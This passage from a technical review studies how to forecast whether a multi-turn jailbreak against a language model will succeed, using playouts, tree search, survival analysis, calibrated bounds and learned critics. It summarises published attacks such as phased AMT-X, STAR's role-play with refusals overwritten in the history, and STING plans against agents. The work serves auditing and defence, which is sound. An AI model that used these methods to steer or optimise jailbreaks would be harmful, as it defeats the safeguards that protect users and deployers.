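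To calculate how relevant a reply is to the attacker's goal, the forecaster must know that goal, which a company monitoring its users usually doesn't. The final reply was also less relevant in long conversations than in short ones, so the same level of relevance can mean different things depending on how long the conversation will last, which nobody knows in advance. The measure captures the topic of a reply, not the target's willingness to help, so a refusal that names the forbidden subject could score as quite relevant.

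A difference between the average success and the average failure also doesn't show how much individual successful and failed conversations overlap. If they overlap heavily, relevance could rise reliably on average across a thousand successful attacks and still be a poor predictor of whether any one attack will succeed.

In another *TROJail* experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted an extra prompt at the start or midpoint of a conversation and kept the other prompts fixed. They sorted the extra prompts into six levels of harmfulness by the score of the target's direct reply, and put refused prompts in the top level. As the level increased, the average final score first rose above that of the original conversations, then fell well below it.

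The harmfulness score of the latest reply can mislead a forecaster because a refusal and an innocent answer both score near zero. A refusal makes a later jailbreak less likely, but after an innocent answer the attack may be progressing as planned. A value model can distinguish the two if it reads the reply, but not if it receives only the score.

### Progress or extra attempts

Longer conversations give attackers more context, but also more tries. Suppose every turn were a fresh attempt with the same chance of success, $q$. The value of a conversation with $n$ turns left would then be $1-(1-q)^n$, whatever the transcript contained, and a forecaster would only need to count turns. In practice $q$ differs between requests, so a run of failures would still suggest that the request is a hard one. But if the exchanges themselves make the target more or less willing to comply, the transcript contains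 information that a turn count doesn't.

Xiong and colleagues found that TROJail's success rate rose with the turn limit and then levelled off, after roughly four turns against Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and more slowly against Llama 3.1 8B. This does not show which account is right, because independent attempts produce the same kind of curve. With a 50% chance per turn, 94% of attacks would succeed within four turns, leaving little room for improvement. The curve is still useful for forecasting, because an attack on Mistral 7B that has not succeeded by turn five probably won't succeed later.

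The budget comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which limited turns, retries and restarts, supports the view that extra attempts account for a large part of some attacks' success. Across four targets, the success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points for ActorBreaker, 12 to 35 for Chain of Attack, and 16 to 31 for XTeaming. These three attacks can switch approach, backtrack repeatedly or restart, so the tighter limits removed many of their chances. Foot-In-The-Door's rate fell by at most 7.5 points, and Crescendo's changed by between −3 and +5 points. Because the limits changed several things at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of another turn in the same conversation.

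Zhang and colleagues also ran complete attacks repeatedly with two prompt generators. Crescendo's followed the same broad strategy on every run, with random variation in its wording and path, while XTeaming's followed a new plan each time. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming's eventually matched it. Chance differences between runs of one strategy can therefore matter as much as a change of strategy, and one failed conversation is weak evidence that the strategy won't work.

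In another experiment in the benchmark, however, Zhang and colleagues swapped only the prompt generator. The most successful generators were those of Crescendo and XTeaming, the two attacks that don't plan their prompts in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the target's replies contain clues about which prompt will work next. If so, a value model could use the same clues. But the generators also differ in other ways, so adapting to the replies may not fully explain their success.

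Comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks are often hard to interpret. *M2S* (2025), which rewrites multi-turn attacks as single prompts, cites success rates above 70% for human multi-turn attacks and below 10% for automated single-turn attacks against strong defences. But the human attackers also differed from the automated ones in skill and effort. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) comes closer to a fair comparison, and reports that prompts with identical content can produce different outcomes depending on how the attacker structures the input. It also warns that protection against single-turn attacks doesn't guarantee protection against multi-turn attacks, or the reverse. Splitting a request over several turns can therefore change the outcome, but it doesn't always help the attacker.

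### What happens when researchers cut the conversation short

Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested the effect of depth more directly. Their attack, AMT-X, proceeds in phases. It starts with harmless conversation and probing, then looks for contradictions in the target's answers, reframes the request, and finally tries to extract the harmful content. They stopped the attack after different phases and measured success on 42 combinations of model and goal. The table adds the nominal number of turns, based on the paper's budget for each phase, and the lenient success rate expected if every turn had the same chance of success as the first four.

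| Last phase allowed | Nominal turns | Lenient success | Strict success | Equal chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Contradictions | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% | 45% |
| Reframing | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 53% |
| Extraction | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% | 64% |

Extra attempts of equal strength can't explain a 62-point jump over two nominal turns, but the later phases also use different kinds of prompts. Without a test in which the attacker starts with reframing, we can't tell whether the earlier turns prepared the target or the attacker had not yet sent the prompts that work.

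The gap between 71.4% and 78.6% could easily be chance, because Shen, Toyoda and Leung ran each shortened version only once and compared it with the best of three complete runs. Stopping after the reframing phase also didn't fully remove the extraction phase, because an early disclosure could still trigger its scoring. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't separate what unlocks the harmful answer from what produces its content.

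A better test would keep the number of attempts the same but remove earlier attempts from the target's context. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this. Its method, STAR, keeps a consistent role-play setting, adapts each prompt to the target's replies, and allows up to seven turns with retries. STAR succeeded on 94% of the requests in a standard benchmark against Llama 3 8B.

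When the researchers removed the accumulated history and sent repeated single-turn queries instead, the attack's success rate fell by 25.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Whether that figure means percentage points or a share of the original rate, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, so it kept most of its success without the history. However, the single-turn queries presumably kept the role-play and softened wording rather than plainly repeating the harmful request.

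Removing retries from STAR lowered success by 19.7%, both because there were fewer attempts and because more refusals stayed in the history and influenced later replies. STAR also replaces refusals in the history with neutral text before it sends the next prompt. Someone using an ordinary chat interface usually can't rewrite the target's replies, so history may help more in STAR than in an ordinary conversation.

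Li, Zhang and colleagues then kept the final query the same and changed what came before it. Shuffling the earlier scenes substantially reduced compliance. Cutting text from each scene or adding a refusal also reduced it. A refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the first scene. These results are the clearest evidence that a transcript's length is not the only thing about it that affects the outcome, and that the same final prompt can have a different Q after different conversations.

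These findings seem to conflict with the short effective horizons, which may be because the experiments removed different things. Wei, Lee and Erichson dropped early prompts and let the target write new replies to the rest, so the shortened conversation still made sense. In the STAR tests, the remaining text could refer to events that were no longer there, which may explain some of the drop. The measures also differ. A horizon is the length of the shortest replay that happened to succeed, while the STAR tests compared how much the target complied under each change.

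In STAR, keeping only the last two scenes led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, which also complicates the idea of a single horizon. More history can therefore weaken an attack, and a short replay that works doesn't show that the earlier turns had no effect. An estimator that reads only the last two exchanges could also miss an early refusal that still makes the target less likely to comply.

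## Estimating by playing the conversation forward

The most direct way to estimate a prompt's value is to continue the conversation from that prompt many times, with a simulated attacker as the user, and calculate the fraction of continuations that lead to a jailbreak. Anyone who can run the target model can do this. Each continuation is called a playout, and the fraction is a Monte Carlo estimate, which is an average over random trials.

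To estimate Q for a candidate prompt $u$ in a conversation state $s$, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Copy the state, which consists of the system prompt, the transcript and the number of turns left. If the simulated attacker has a plan that isn't in the transcript, copy that too.
2. Send $u$ to the target and let it draw a reply under its usual decoding settings.
3. Let the simulated attacker write the next prompt, and carry on until a reply reaches the judge's threshold or the turns run out.
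4. Record 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
5. Return to the copied state, repeat, and average the results.

Copying the conversation state is trivial when it is only text, but harder when the target is an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents, and the conversation history includes their tool calls and the outputs. If the tools change files or accounts, each playout also needs its own copy of those files and accounts.

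### How many playouts, and what they cost

With $n$ playouts and results $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, the estimate and its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) are

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{n}}$$

With 20 playouts and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/20}$, or about 10 percentage points, so the estimate will often come out at 20% or 40%. The error varies inversely with the square root of the number of playouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

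Twenty playouts are usually enough to tell a hopeless prompt from a promising one, but too few to rank similar prompts reliably. Suppose two prompts have true values of 0.3 and 0.4. With 20 playouts each, the lower-value prompt gets more successes about one time in five, and the two tie about one time in ten. The evaluator needs about 180 playouts per prompt for the 0.1 gap to be twice its standard error.

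Rare jailbreaks are even harder to estimate. If the true rate is 2%, 50 playouts will include no jailbreaks 36% of the time, since $0.98^{50}=0.36$. The estimate is then zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero too, as if the estimate were certain. After 50 playouts without a jailbreak, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 6%, because a higher rate would produce at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

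Suppose an auditor compares eight candidate prompts by running 20 six-turn playouts for each. Choosing one prompt then takes up to $8\times20\times6=960$ target replies. The simulated attacker also has to write up to 800 prompts, because the candidate fills the first of the six turns, and the judge has to check every reply if playouts are to stop at the first jailbreak. Repeating this at each turn of a six-turn conversation, with shorter playouts as the end approaches, takes up to $160\times(6+5+4+3+2+1)=3{,}360$ target replies, compared with six for the conversation itself.

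The auditor can use fewer playouts by dividing them unevenly among the candidates. Running five playouts for each of the eight candidates, ten more for each of the best four and 20 more for each of the best two takes 120 playouts instead of 160, and each finalist gets 35. The risk is that the first round eliminates an effective prompt, since one with a true jailbreak rate of 30% has a 17% chance of producing no jailbreaks in five playouts.

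### The simulated attacker decides which value comes out

The value of a prompt depends on the attacker, so the average over playouts estimates the value for whoever plays the user in them. Running more playouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the value for a different attacker.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) criticise existing evaluations for relying on fixed sequences of attack prompts. A playout that used such a sequence would estimate the value for an attacker who never reacts to the target's replies. A playout estimate also needs to be reported with the limits on retries and restarts, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for every evaluation.

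A defender has a further difficulty, because the playouts should represent the real mix of users. If one user in 1,000 wants a harmful answer, 20 playouts that draw users from this mix will include no attacker 98% of the time. It takes fewer playouts to simulate attackers and ordinary users separately and then combine the two averages, weighted by how likely each type of user is given the transcript so far. Those weights have to come from data about real users, because playouts can't supply them.

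### Beam search and tree search

An auditor searching the tree of possible conversations takes a risk by keeping only the best candidate at each turn, since a conversation that looks slightly worse at turn two may be the better one by turn five. Beam search keeps several conversations instead. In Jao and Lampinen's system, the auditor model proposes two next prompts for each of four conversations, the target answers all eight, and the four highest-scoring conversations go on to the next turn. The system scores all the candidates afresh each turn, so it can drop a conversation at turn six that it kept at turn five. Over 12 turns, this takes $4\times2\times12=96$ target replies.

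Monte Carlo beam search scores each conversation by averaging over playouts. Running twenty playouts to the turn limit for each of the eight conversations, at every turn, would add as many as $160\times(11+10+\dots+1)=10{,}560$ replies to the 96 needed without playouts. Jao and Lampinen therefore don't use playouts for the ranking. They compare scores that take less compute, including a forecast by a strong language model that reads the transcript and a linear probe on the target's internal activations.

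Jao and Lampinen also ran the beam search with survivors picked at random. Even this version had a higher average peak judge score than a Petri audit with a matched token budget on all three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model. However, they report clearly separated intervals only for the versions with a real ranking. Part of the benefit of beam search seems to come from keeping several conversations open, regardless of how good the value estimates are. They note that the random version still doesn't sample conversations evenly, because a capable auditor writes all its prompts.

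Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through programs that play Go, decides more flexibly where to spend playouts. It keeps the whole tree of conversations tried so far and works in rounds. Each round starts at the root and follows promising prompts down to the edge of the tree, adds one new prompt there, runs a playout from it, and adds the result to the running average of every prompt along the path. A common rule for choosing which prompt to follow picks the one with the largest

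$$\hat Q(s,u)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n(s,u)}}$$

Here $n(s,u)$ is the number of times the search has tried prompt $u$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the total number of tries in that state, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours prompts it has tried less often. Suppose one prompt has succeeded in 30% of 40 tries and another in 20% of 5 tries. With $c=0.5$ their scores are 0.45 and 0.64, so the search tries the second prompt next, even though its success rate so far is lower.

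Conversations fit this method less well than Go does. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, each leading to exactly one position, while an attacker has unlimited prompts and the same prompt leads to a different reply each time. If the search draws a new reply on every visit, it almost never returns to the same state and can't build up averages there. If it stores one reply per prompt and reuses it, a lucky reply is counted as if the attacker could choose it, and the estimate of Q for that prompt is too high. Storing several replies per prompt reduces the problem but multiplies the computation. A lucky reply helps an auditor who only wants to find one transcript with the bad behaviour, but it misleads anyone who reads the search's averages as probabilities.

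### Shorter playouts with a learned value

A value function can take over before the playout reaches the end. The evaluator plays $m$ turns and then asks a learned function $\hat V$ for the value of the state reached. If a jailbreak has already happened, the playout counts as 1:

$$\hat Q_m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\begin{cases}1 & \text{if playout } i \text{ reached a jailbreak within } m \text{ turns}\\ \hat V\big(s^{(i)}_m\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

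Cutting six-turn playouts to two turns reduces the 960 replies to 320. Jao and Lampinen cite as a precedent the Go program AlphaGo, which used a learned value network in place of playouts that required a lot of computation.

Short playouts can also be more precise than long ones. For the earlier prompt with a Q of 0.40, the value becomes 0.7 or 0.1 with equal probability once the target replies. Twenty full playouts estimate this Q with a standard error of 11 points, because every playout ends in a 0 or a 1. With a perfect $\hat V$, the evaluator can stop each playout after one reply and average the values, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points from 20 replies. Full six-turn playouts would need about 320 replies for the same precision.

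Any real $\hat V$ makes errors, though, and they don't average out. If $\hat V$ is 0.1 too high in every state, the estimate settles at 0.50 however many replies the evaluator draws. An error of the same size for every candidate preserves their ranking, but an error that favours one kind of prompt can change it. Longer playouts depend less on $\hat V$ because more of them reach a jailbreak or the turn limit before $\hat V$ is needed.

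### When the jailbreak happens

A playout also records the turn at which the jailbreak happened. Survival analysis can use this timing, since it is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse or the failure of a machine part.

Let $T$ be the number of turns from now until the first jailbreak. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of a jailbreak at turn $t$ given that none has happened before, and the survival function $S(t)$ is the chance of getting past turn $t$ without one:

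$$h(t)=P(T=t\mid T\ge t),\qquad S(t)=P(T>t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\big(1-h(j)\big)$$

If the hazards over the next three turns are 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance of surviving all three is $0.95\times0.90\times0.80=0.684$, so the chance of a jailbreak within three turns is 31.6%. If $k$ turns remain, $1-S(k)$ equals the probability form of $V^{\pi}$.

The hazards contain more information than this total. A constant hazard of about 12% per turn also gives 31.6% over three turns. But after two turns without a jailbreak, the chance of one on the last turn is about 12% with the constant hazard and 20% with the rising hazards. A monitor that receives only the three-turn total can't distinguish these cases.

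Survival analysis also handles censoring, where a conversation stops before a jailbreak happens. If an auditor runs out of budget at turn five, we know only that $T$ is greater than five.

Suppose 100 conversations start and ten reach a jailbreak at turn one. The auditor then stops 40 of the other 90 to save money. Of the 50 that continue, ten reach a jailbreak at turn two. Counting 20 jailbreaks in 100 conversations gives 20%, which treats the 40 stopped conversations as if they had safely passed turn two. Leaving them out gives 20 in 60, or 33%, which forgets that all 40 had passed turn one. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. With $d_j$ jailbreaks among the $n_j$ conversations still running at turn $j$,

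$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $\hat S(2)=(1-10/100)\times(1-10/50)=0.72$, so the estimated chance of a jailbreak by turn two is 28%.

This is right only if the 40 stopped conversations were like the 50 that went on. If the auditor stopped the 40 least promising ones, and none of them would have led to a jailbreak at turn two, the true figure is 20%. An auditor who uses a value function to decide which conversations to drop therefore breaks the assumption behind the usual estimate.

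### What a falling hazard means

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied these tools to the simplest kind of persistence. The study sent each of 60 harmful requests to three small models up to ten times, word for word, and stopped at the first jailbreak. On Phi-3 Mini, 57% of the requests had produced no jailbreak after five tries and 48% after ten. The average hazard was therefore about 11% per try over the first five tries and 3% over the last five. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, 90% and 93% of the requests produced no jailbreak in ten tries.

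The hazard can fall from one try to the next even if the model isn't getting harder to jailbreak. Suppose half the requests succeed 50% of the time on every try and the other half never succeed. The hazard is 25% on the first try, then falls to 17% on the second and 10% on the third, because the easy requests leave the pool as they succeed. Topol suggests that the spikes in Phi-3 Mini's hazard over the first six tries may mark a window in which the safety guardrails weaken. But the protocol starts with a fresh conversation, and if that applies to every try, earlier tries can't weaken the guardrails, because the model has no memory of them. A mix of easy and hard requests is the more likely explanation.

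In a real multi-turn conversation, the exchanges can also change the hazard. A curve averaged over many requests mixes this effect with the loss of the easy cases. Repeated playouts from the same state can separate the two, at least for that state and attacker, because they all start from the same request and transcript.

Topol describes the hazards of Llama and Qwen as largely constant, which is hard to establish from six jailbreaks on Llama and four on Qwen. The reported median time to a jailbreak on Llama is two tries, but this appears to cover only the six requests that worked and to leave out the 54 censored ones, which survived all ten tries. The median for all 60 is therefore more than ten tries. Labelling errors also affect the curves, because the judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases.

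### Discovery curves for agents

Talokar and colleagues apply survival analysis to longer attacks. In their testing system, STING, one language model writes a plan for a harmful task and another carries it out in conversation with the target agent. Two more models check each reply for refusals and for progress through the plan. An attack succeeds when the agent completes every phase of a plan. STING tries up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success. The prompts are 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark.

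In this study time runs in plans, which Talokar and colleagues call strategies, and not in turns. If $S_H$ is the first strategy that works for harmful task $H$, the discovery function is

$$\mathrm{Dis}(s)=P(S_H\le s)=1-\mathrm{Sur}(s)$$

where Sur is the survival function. The hazard is the chance that the next plan works after all the earlier ones have failed. It can help an auditor decide whether an eighth plan is worth the money, but it can't help a monitor decide whether turn four of the current conversation is dangerous.

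Talokar and colleagues estimate the discovery curves with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Because every run here continues until it succeeds or reaches the same limit, the curve is just the share of prompts with a success by plan $s$. The estimator would be useful if some runs stopped early for other reasons.

To compare curves, the paper adds up their heights into a single number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

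$$\mathrm{RMJD}(S_{\max})=\sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}}\mathrm{Dis}(s)$$

Attacks on two agents could each succeed on 60% of the prompts after ten plans. An agent's RMJD would be 6 if all the successes came with the first plan, but 0.6 if they all came with the tenth. The two agents would look equally safe by an ordinary success rate.

The same framework can estimate how a condition of the attack, such as its language, changes the hazard. Talokar and colleagues use a Cox model, which gives each harmful task its own baseline hazard and multiplies it by a factor for the condition:

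$$h_{H}(s\mid x)=h^{0}_{H}(s)\,e^{\beta^{\top}x}$$

If the factor for a language were 1.5, a plan with a 10% hazard in English would have a 15% hazard in that language. The baseline can vary with the difficulty of the task, but the model assumes the same factor for every task and plan. Across six languages other than English, Talokar and colleagues found that success was not consistently higher in languages with less training data, contrary to common findings for chatbots.

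More attempts helped, with diminishing returns. On Qwen3-Next, the average AgentHarm score, which measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, was 35.1 for single prompts, 67.8 with up to five plans and 72.7 with up to ten. The last five plans added only 4.9 points. As with Topol's repeated prompts, this may simply mean that the tasks still unsolved after five plans are the hard ones.

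A discovery curve forecasts an average conversation because it ignores what the target has written in this one. A value model needs a hazard that depends on the transcript. Someone could train a model to output $h(t\mid s)$ for each coming turn and multiply the results as above, but survival analysis doesn't guarantee that the trained hazards will be right.

### Bounds with a guarantee

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many responses a language model will generate to a prompt $X$ before the first unsafe one. The bound's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model trained to predict this number. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, the distribution of this waiting time $T$ carries the same information as $p$. But $T$ still makes sense when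 each response depends on earlier ones, as it does when an attacker keeps revising the prompt.

Their method doesn't estimate $T$ directly. It produces a lower bound $\hat L(X)$ such that, for a chosen error rate $\alpha$,

$$P\big(T\ge\hat L(X)\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound should be correct for at least 90% of future prompts, which makes it cautious. If each response to a prompt independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe one takes 50 responses on average. But the best possible 90% bound is six, because the chance of an unsafe response among the first six already exceeds 10%.

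The method starts with a model trained to predict quantiles of $T$. For each level $\tau$, the model outputs $\hat q_\tau(X)$, an estimate of the point before which the first unsafe response will arrive with probability $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ gives a lower, safer bound. Because the model may be badly wrong, the method uses held-out prompts to estimate how often the bound at each level is too high. It then picks the highest level for which that share is at most $\alpha$ at that level and every lower one. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give a model's predictions a guaranteed error rate.

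When unsafe responses are rare, checking whether a bound of 100 is too high may require generating nearly 100 responses. If the budget allows an average of ten responses per prompt, giving every prompt exactly ten will never test that bound. The evaluator could instead pick one prompt in ten at random, generate up to 100 responses for each, and count every failure ten times to account for the prompts not tested. The weighted count is correct on average, but large weights make it unstable. Davidov and colleagues choose the allocation that keeps the average weight as low as the budget allows, with a cap on the largest weight.

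The proof assumes that the held-out and future prompts are independent draws from the same population. It also requires the evaluator to decide how long to test each prompt before seeing any of its responses, because stopping when the responses look safe would recreate the problem of the 40 dropped conversations. This decision may depend on the prompt itself. The audit function that labels responses also defines what "unsafe" means, so its mistakes carry over into the bound. The proof allows any dependence among the responses to one prompt.

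Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used to build the bound. In the simplified form that the paper gives, the share of correct bounds is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out prompts and $\gamma$ is the largest weight. The last term can be big. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, 1,000 held-out prompts and a largest weight of 5, the formula promises only 54% correct bounds, not 90%. With 10,000 prompts it promises 79%. Coverage in practice may be much closer to 90%, since a proof of this kind allows for the worst case, but anyone who wants the proven guarantee needs a lot of data.

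Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for measuring toxic text. They report more informative bounds and more reliable risk estimates than the baselines gave. After calibration, getting a bound for a new prompt takes one query to the trained model and no playouts. But they counted repeated responses to one prompt, and toxic text is a different outcome from a jailbreak that an attacker works towards over several turns.

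### From repeated prompts to conversations

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), by Feldman and Romano of the same group, applies the approach to multi-turn conversations and allocates the testing budget dynamically. A dynamic budget is attractive here because the early turns hint at which conversations are worth continuing. But dropping conversations because their transcripts look unpromising is the kind of selective stopping that biased the Kaplan–Meier example.

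Randomising which conversations to continue, with known probabilities, solves the problem in principle. Suppose 100 conversations have passed turn one. Half look promising and have a 40% chance of a jailbreak at turn two, while the rest have a 4% chance. The evaluator continues all 50 promising conversations and a random one in five of the others. On average, the promising group produces 20 jailbreaks and the ten others produce 0.4, so the raw rate across the 60 conversations is 34%. Counting each of the ten others five times gives the true rate of 22 jailbreaks per 100 conversations, though the evaluator continued only 60. The estimate is noisier than it would be if all 100 were continued, because one chance jailbreak among the ten counts as five.

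*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) builds on both earlier papers and handles tasks that arrive one after another. Its method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need to finish each task. In the experiments, it decides at random, with a known probability, whether to run the agent up to the bound or not at all. PROBE raises later bounds after one turns out too low and lowers them after one holds. For tasks it doesn't run, it uses the model's own estimate of the chance of an error, with a correction that keeps the feedback right on average even if the estimate is wrong.

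The guarantee covers the average over the whole stream of tasks, which no longer have to come from one fixed population. It does require that the decision to stop be independent of the unseen finishing time, given the information the method already has, and that every task have some minimum chance of running. The proof also subtracts an allowance from the 90% target. If that minimum chance is one in ten, random variation alone accounts for about 22 percentage points of the allowance after 1,000 tasks, at 90% confidence.

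The measured results were much better than that. PROBE's coverage stayed close to the 90% target on software engineering, medical document retrieval and instruction following, and its bounds were tighter than those of a simpler calibrated method. Uncalibrated predictions fell short of the target on the first two tasks. None of these experiments involved jailbreaks, although Maor Lotan and colleagues say the framework can also measure the time until unsafe behaviour.

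A lower bound on the number of turns before a jailbreak suits that purpose better than an upper bound, because a conversation that never leads to a jailbreak satisfies every lower bound. If 30% of conversations never lead to one, and the model can't tell which, no finite upper bound can be right 90% of the time.

### Correct on average, wrong about the attack

A bound that is correct for 90% of conversations may still be useless for the ones that contain a jailbreak. Suppose a company handles 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them no jailbreak happens, and in the other 100 an attacker succeeds at turn two. A monitor that predicts "no jailbreak before turn three" for every conversation meets the 90% target exactly, but it is wrong about all 100 attacks.

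The guarantee doesn't rule this out. Maor Lotan and colleagues state that theirs holds on average over the stream of tasks, not for each task or subgroup, and the guarantee of Davidov and colleagues likewise applies to future prompts taken together. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A lower bound of one is always correct, because no jailbreak can happen before the first response, so a model that has learned nothing can still meet the guarantee by giving very low bounds. A good model gives higher bounds for safe conversations while keeping the bounds for dangerous ones low.

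A bound calibrated at the start of conversations also may not hold partway through them. The conversations that reach turn three without a jailbreak differ from the full set, with fewer easy targets and perhaps more patient attackers. To make a calibrated forecast at turn three, the evaluator has to calibrate on conversations that also reached turn three, and fewer conversations will be available for calibration at turn eight.

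Playouts avoid this problem because they all start from the conversation being evaluated. Twenty playouts estimate that conversation's value with an error the evaluator can calculate, whether or not other conversations resemble it. But playouts need a simulated attacker, unlike calibration on recorded conversations. Since a calibrated bound takes almost no compute, an evaluator could use it to choose which conversations to play forward. Running 20 six-turn playouts for each of 1,000 conversations would take 120,000 target replies, while running them for only the 50 conversations with the lowest bounds would take 6,000. However, an attack with a wrongly high bound would then get no playouts.

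## Training a value function on finished conversations

Every playout estimate requires the target to generate new replies. A learned value function moves most of that computation into training. Once trained on finished conversations, it can score a new one with a single pass through a neural network. Reinforcement learning researchers call a network that predicts later reward a critic, because it usually evaluates the actions of a second network, the policy, during the policy's training.

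A critic for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the last layer, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, with a layer that outputs a single number.

### Learning from the final outcome

The simplest training method labels every state in a conversation with the conversation's outcome $G$, which is 1 if it reached a jailbreak and 0 if it didn't. Training then adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error over all conversations $i$ and turns $t$:

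$$L(\phi)=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big(V_\phi(s_{i,t})-G_i\big)^2$$

This label is the full return, or Monte Carlo target. It is always 0 or 1, even for a state with a value of 0.4. But if 40 of 100 similar states lead to a jailbreak, predicting 0.4 for all of them gives the smallest squared error, so the critic can learn probabilities from outcomes alone. Long conversations almost never repeat exactly, so the estimate depends on which conversations the network treats as similar.

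The same data can train either V or Q. The critic learns V if each training transcript ends with the target's reply, and Q if it ends with the user's prompt. A critic that has learned Q can score a new prompt without querying the target, but the randomness of the target's reply makes Q harder to learn. For the earlier prompt with a Q of 0.40, even a perfect forecast has an average squared error of 0.24 before the reply, compared with 0.15 after it.

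### Learning from the next prediction

A temporal-difference target replaces the final outcome with the critic's own prediction one turn later:

$$y_t=r(s_t)+\gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1})$$

One-step labels vary less than full-return labels. For a state that leads to values of 0.7 and 0.1 equally often, full-return labels have a variance of 0.24, while one-step labels have a variance of 0.09 if the critic's next predictions are correct. If those predictions are 0.2 too high, the labels are too, and more data of the same kind won't fix them. Early in training, the critic's predictions are mostly guesses. Full-return labels have no bias because they don't depend on those predictions.

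One-step targets also work for unfinished conversations. If an auditor stops at turn five, the first four transitions can still train the critic.

A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two kinds of target. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, write the mixture in terms of the one-step errors $\delta_t$:

$$\delta_t=r(s_t)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),\qquad G^{\lambda}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

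Suppose the critic's predictions over three turns are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and then a jailbreak occurs. With no discounting, the target for the first state is 0.5 if $\lambda=0$ and 1 if $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.5$ it is $0.3+0.2+0.5\times0.3+0.25\times0.2=0.70$. Venkatraman and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ in their experiments, so they accept noisy labels to avoid the bias.

### Few successes, few informative labels

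If an attacker succeeds in 2% of conversations, a thousand six-turn conversations contain up to 6,000 states but only about 20 successes. All the states labeled as successes come from those 20 or so conversations.

The training error also falls only slightly when the critic learns to recognise risky conversations. A critic that always predicts 0.02 has an average squared error of 0.0196. Suppose that half of the successful jailbreaks come from a recognisable group of 50 conversations, where the risk is 20%. A critic that predicts the correct rate for this group and for the rest lowers the error only to 0.0179, even though the group has ten times the average risk.

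*S3AC* (2026) reports a similar shortage in training a reasoning model. Only 5.0% of the untrained policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. Early in the main training run, a critic first trained on responses from several policies made more accurate predictions than one trained on a single policy, but the advantage shrank as the second critic adapted.

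The equivalent in red teaming would be to add conversations from stronger attackers. These would provide more successes, but their labels would be too high for a weaker attacker, so the critic would need further training on conversations from the attacker of interest. Throwing away most of the failures would also make the learned values too high. A critic trained on 20 successes and 20 failures would learn an average value of 0.5 instead of, say, the true 0.02, unless the training corrected for the selection.

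Another option is to label each turn by how harmful it already is, which gives many more labels but trains the model to detect current harm rather than predict a later jailbreak. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward models for mathematical reasoning, similarly distinguishes whether the steps so far are correct from whether they will lead to a correct answer. It cites evidence that the two can be unrelated, and that a model with a separate output for each did better than one that predicted only later success.

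### The critics in hierarchical red teaming

Belaire and colleagues train critics on attacks. In their attacker, a high-level policy writes a guide and a low-level policy turns it into a prompt. Each policy has its own critic, a small network with one hidden layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

The high-level critic, $Q_1$, takes in the conversation so far, the guide $g$ and the harmful goal $\sigma$. Its reward depends on two scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. If $h$ is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe", $u$ the prompt and $a$ the target's reply, then

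$$Q_1(s,g,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(a)-h(u)+\gamma V_1(s',\sigma)\big]$$

with $\gamma=0.99$. The reward is high when the reply looks harmful and the prompt doesn't. Even an exact $Q_1$ would therefore not be the probability of a jailbreak. A prompt scored at 0.6 that gets a reply scored at 0.9 earns 0.3, while a prompt scored at 0.1 that gets a reply scored at 0.5 earns 0.4. The second exchange earns more, although its reply is less harmful.

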